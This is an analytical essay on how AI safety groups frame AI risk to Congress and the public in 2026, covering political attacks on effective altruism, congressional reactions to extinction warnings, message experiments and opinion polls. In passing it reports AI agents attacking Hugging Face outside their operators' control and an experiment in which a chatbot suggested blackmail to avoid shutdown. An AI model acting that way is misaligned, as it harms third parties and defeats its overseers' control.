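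Security language did not help Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the White House. He had argued for keeping chips from China and for a lead by democracies. An official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, that when Amodei's staff asked about a meeting with Trump in 2026, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The official was judging Amodei himself rather than his wording, which shows that things other than language can decide who gets a meeting.

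### The attacks of September 2026

People in AI safety avoided the term "effective altruism" partly to protect themselves. By the autumn of 2026, Open Philanthropy had changed its name, Anthropic's leaders had disowned the label, and many others in the field had quietly dropped it. The Trump administration still attacked the movement by name.

The Pentagon's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", was part of a wider campaign. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump called fears about AI a hoax like "Russiagate" and told Nvidia's chief executive that "the robots will not be taking over". Officials said the movement's worldview would make America fall behind China. *Behind the Trump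 administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

A week later, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers was circulating in the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The adviser also named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela as builders of the network, although both have said they don't identify with it.

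Anthropic had therefore tried harder than anyone to distance itself from the label, and this did not protect it. Opponents could still look up its investors and its founders' relatives. The case is a poor test for smaller groups, though, because Anthropic had fallen out with the administration over other matters that year and its own staff had just set off the panic about extinction. According to Curi and Caputo, Trump's allies also saw Amodei's politics as an easy target. ControlAI and MIRI, which talk about extinction constantly, do not appear in Scribner's account. The administration seems to have picked opponents more for their prominence and money than for their vocabulary. Dropping the label may still have helped some groups escape attention, but there is no way to count the attacks it prevented.

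### Extinction returns to Washington

While officials were attacking effective altruism, the movement's best-known worry reached Congress in blunt terms. Jacob Coxon wrote in a September 8 resignation post that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under control, publicly agreed. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%.

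Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. Most were Democrats, but the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) contrasts the rush of proposals with years of limited action. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on September 16. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares these sentences to the penalties for illegally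 developing nuclear weapons.

Some of this had begun before Coxon's post. On the day Coxon resigned, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain. By November, the idea of a special committee had reached the center of the Democratic Party. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) described automated AI research as a potential threat to the world that Congress had to address quickly.

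Despite the attention to AI, eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) found little consensus on whether Washington should intervene, or how. House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the election.

These events are the best evidence that extinction language can get Congress's attention, but the speakers were unusual. Coxon had given up his equity in Anthropic to speak, and Hubinger still worked there. An advocacy group repeating their words would not have the same authority. García Martínez similarly found the same warning easier to deliver when it was signed by the people who build AI.

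### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. According to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), an executive order signed that day required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI, without changing its legal definition.

The administration refers to all AI, including chatbots that draft memos, by almost the same word that MIRI and ControlAI use for a technology they want to prohibit. A sudden increase in how often "superintelligence" appears in federal documents is therefore not evidence that AI safety groups have gained influence.

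The accord's commitments are voluntary but have some substance. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Anthropic was one of them, so a company can be under attack from the White House and still be included in its agreements.

The main request of the Center for AI Policy, which spoke of extinction, was also for outside audits, specifically mandatory ones. This overlap doesn't show that talk of extinction influenced the accord, just as the overlap between the AI Action Plan and the Action Fund's requests doesn't show that talk of security influenced the plan.

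### Other reasons why doors opened

AI changed more than anyone's vocabulary did. By September 2026 it was much better at hacking, working alone and speeding up AI research, so a lawmaker who had ignored a warning in 2023 could see more reason to listen.

Security incidents gave Congress something specific to ask about. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The attack was both a computer security breach and a case of AI acting outside its operators' control, so it made national security language and existential-risk language more credible.

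Money is another explanation, since members of Congress notice large sums whatever language comes with them. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, partly on export controls and AI safety standards. That is more than four times what the Action Fund seems to have spent in all of 2025. By the end of June, the two largest AI political committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 congressional candidates, according to a CNBC analysis in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

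Groups also hired people whom Republicans already knew. Starr's *Lobbying Report* (2026), a federal filing, lists two former members of Congress as lobbyists, including Chris Stewart of Public First Action, alongside former aides to Nancy Pelosi and several Republicans. The issues it lists include "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence" as well as national security, chip controls and funding for research on controlling AI. Stewart had not mentioned humanity when he listed the dangers to the press, but his lobbying team named superintelligence in the public filing. Republicans who agree to meet him may do so simply because they know him.

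The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed by the former Tea Party organizer Brendan Steinhauser, lists bills on chips, jobs and children's use of chatbots and does not mention superintelligence. Groups with conservative connections can evidently use either vocabulary, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the connections from the effect of the language. The letter to Trump from Humans First raises the same difficulty, because its signatories were his allies.

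Public opinion was also shifting. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 80% of respondents were concerned about AI, and 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities. A later Politico poll, cited by Forlini, found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Republican politicians also had their own reasons for concern. For *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf interviewed some of the people behind the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against blocking state AI laws. They talked about protecting children, states' rights and religion. Steinhauser told Woolf that the central issue for the right was "man's place in the cosmos". So when an advocate came to brief these politicians on Chinese chip smuggling, they might have been receptive for reasons unrelated to China.

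### A comparison that would isolate wording

The simplest way to isolate the effect of wording is an experiment with meeting requests. An organization would email a few hundred legislative offices, giving each one a reason chosen at random from extinction, national security and competition with China. The sender, length and policy request would be the same in every email. The organization would then record which offices replied, whether they sent a member or a junior aide, whether they agreed to a second meeting, and whether they supported the request.

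ControlAI already does most of what an experiment on its pitch would require. It contacts many strangers, asks them all for the same thing and records who signs. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch constant and using the rest to try new ideas. If the group chose those variations at random and published the results, including the failures, its figures would be much more informative.

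The experiment would measure first meetings better than influence on laws, which take years and involve many other people. Staff in different offices talk to each other, so the versions would have to go to separate parties, regions or countries, or go out at nearly the same time. The sender would also have to believe every reason in the emails, or the experiment would be deceptive. ControlAI could honestly write about extinction or national security but would struggle to urge America to win the race, so the Action Fund might be the better group to send that letter.

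## Whether the different messages persuade

People who favor security language expect talk of extinction to put many listeners off, while Nate Soares and others who favor plain speech think listeners take it better than advocates fear. Experiments can test both predictions. Researchers have compared different warnings about AI on members of the public, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns legislative offices to receive different warnings.

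### Experiments on the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the largest tests, three experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people. All were American except for 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

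People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. These increases are small, but people read only five headlines.

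The headlines did not consistently make people care less about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

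Warnings about extinction can change what people believe, at least for the length of a survey, but that doesn't show that they make anyone act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

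Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it placed fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The weapons theme is the closest to security language of the six themes in these experiments, and its results among Trump voters are somewhat encouraging for supporters of that language. But the themes did not include competition with China, which is central to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's program.

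The method only ranks messages against each other, so a message in last place might still persuade people who would otherwise have heard nothing. A ranking therefore can't show that extinction messages are "ineffective", as Trippenbach and colleagues call them. There were also only three messages per theme, so a single weak one could noticeably lower a theme's average. One strange line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written line about extinction could have done the same for that theme.

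Human extinction ranked last in a British trial as well as in the American test, which makes the low ranking harder to dismiss. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, published a preregistered experiment that measured 3,467 British adults' willingness to act after they read about different AI harms. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Jobs did worse than in the American test, so the best everyday message may depend on the country or the method.

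### Why extinction might be a hard message to hear

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the weakness of extinction messages:

- **Thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They may then avoid or reject whatever reminded them.
- **Exponential growth.** People underestimate anything that keeps doubling, even when they are well educated and know about the error. A story in which AI rapidly improves itself therefore feels unrealistic.
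- **Lack of personal relevance.** People engage more with information they can connect to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but any parent can imagine losing a child.

All three come from general psychology, in studies of subjects such as advertising and conversations with cancer patients. The researchers acknowledge that applying them to AI is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence for it. Extinction ranked low in their message test, but the test can't show why.

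The researchers have some indirect evidence about relevance. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at about the same time. The 2023 extinction statement had produced a peak in searches for "AI extinction", but from a very low base. Search data is volatile, as they say, and a person can worry about something without searching for it.

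Their results fit the third explanation better than the first. The theme of weapons of mass destruction also involves mass death, and focus group participants brought up teenage suicide when discussing children, yet both themes beat extinction. The researchers themselves cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film that showed Americans a nuclear war, as an example of a film that mobilized the public. They attribute its success to familiarity, since viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If thoughts of death were the main obstacle, the film should have failed. Hoes and Gilardi's readers also became more concerned after reading about extinction, which one would not expect if most people rejected the subject defensively.

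### Did concern about losing control fall?

Some supporters of everyday messages cite the claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The figure comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety. The foundation's survey, *On the Razor's Edge*, covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. One round of interviews can't show a fall, so the comparison must depend on an earlier poll.

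Philip Trippenbach, the lead author of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, works at the foundation, and he and his colleagues describe the trend differently. Citing the same survey and a 2023 British government poll, they say concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. The fall may therefore come from comparing two different questions and is not safe to rely on.

YouGov's American data does not show a fall either. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Three years of warnings and rapid AI progress seem to have left conservatives about as worried as before, which gives groups that lobby Republicans a reason to try a different message.

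The foundation's findings about priorities are more solid. People ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about AI, 60% worried about its effect on relationships and 57% about jobs.

### Why the polls give different pictures

The Politico poll of September 2026 seems to contradict all this, since 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called that outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw very little risk or none. Majorities of both Kamala Harris's voters (70%) and Trump's (60%) saw at least a moderate risk.

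The pollster questioned 2,064 adults between September 13 and 15, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and just after the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown. Those events may have raised the figures. The wording also matters, because someone who thought AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone could reasonably call that a moderate risk. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a set of studies in the United States and China, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%.

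When a pollster asked about likelihood instead, the number was much lower. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought in early summer that AI was likely to cause human extinction. But in a Yahoo/YouGov poll from late 2025, which Android Central reported, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity". The answers probably depend heavily on the exact wording and the other questions in the poll, since half of those people are unlikely to have changed their minds within months.

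Answers also depend heavily on whether the pollster mentions AI. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked British adults to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction over the next century, without giving them a list. Only 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear or similar weapons. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity and still didn't rank it that high. The polls and the message tests can therefore both be right, because many people will agree that AI might kill everyone if a pollster raises the subject, but few have it on their minds or would act on it.

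Security concerns also poll well. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% thought people might soon use AI in dangerous ways, such as developing weapons. That matches the Politico figure, but we can't tell from separate questions which worry is stronger. Quinnipiac University Poll asked about both in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It found that 73% were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

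The China argument has less public support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll on how important several goals were for the government. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, but slightly under half said so of competing with China. The poll measured priorities and didn't test messages, but it suggests that the Action Fund's main theme would not be the best one for a public campaign.

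### Paid video creators

Some AI safety groups began taking the extinction warning to the public anyway. For about a decade, wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described a drive, under way by 2025, to reach ordinary people through online video. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their posts to concern AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects since launching a digital media program in 2025, and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

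ControlAI, which was already briefing lawmakers, found that hiring creators greatly increased its reach. The videos on its own YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science program SciShow received 1.8 million.

Some of the videos cover how fast AI is improving rather than extinction, and Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, mostly discusses AI and work. But alarming words attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel on AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then reached 10 million views.

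This does not refute the message tests, because views measure curiosity rather than persuasion. People may watch a frightening video without believing it or acting on it. SciShow host Hank Green took ControlAI's sponsorship but said he personally leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

The groups could find out fairly cheaply what their videos achieve. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for its message experiments, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects look for donors. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend about seven times that amount on creators each month.

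### From the public to congressional staff

A group that mainly briefs congressional staff can't assume that staff react as the public does. Staff hear from advocates all day, can ask questions, and have to consider what their employer could support. Audiences can also respond differently to the same sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares surveys that used the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Some of that gap may come from the different dates, but it is large enough that predicting Senate aides' reactions from voters' responses is risky.

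*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023, but it does not compare messages.

Hoes and Gilardi's results need the same caution. In 2023 Deborah Raji warned that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias and misinformation. Individual readers can worry about both, but a committee with a limited number of hearings may have to choose between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

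Public results are more useful to such a group as information about voters, because staff care what constituents think. An advocate can truthfully tell a Republican office that most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, but hardly anyone votes on the issue. While that remains so, Trippenbach and colleagues argue, elites and institutions will largely decide AI policy. They want to mobilize people over jobs and children, then use that pressure to win rules such as mandatory testing and independent audits, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the effort could stop at narrow fixes such as age limits for chatbots.

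A lobbying group could help prevent that by having a bill ready that covers both kinds of harm. The group can learn little from the experiments about what to say first to an aide, because they were designed with petitions and letters to representatives in mind, and an aide receives these rather than sends them.
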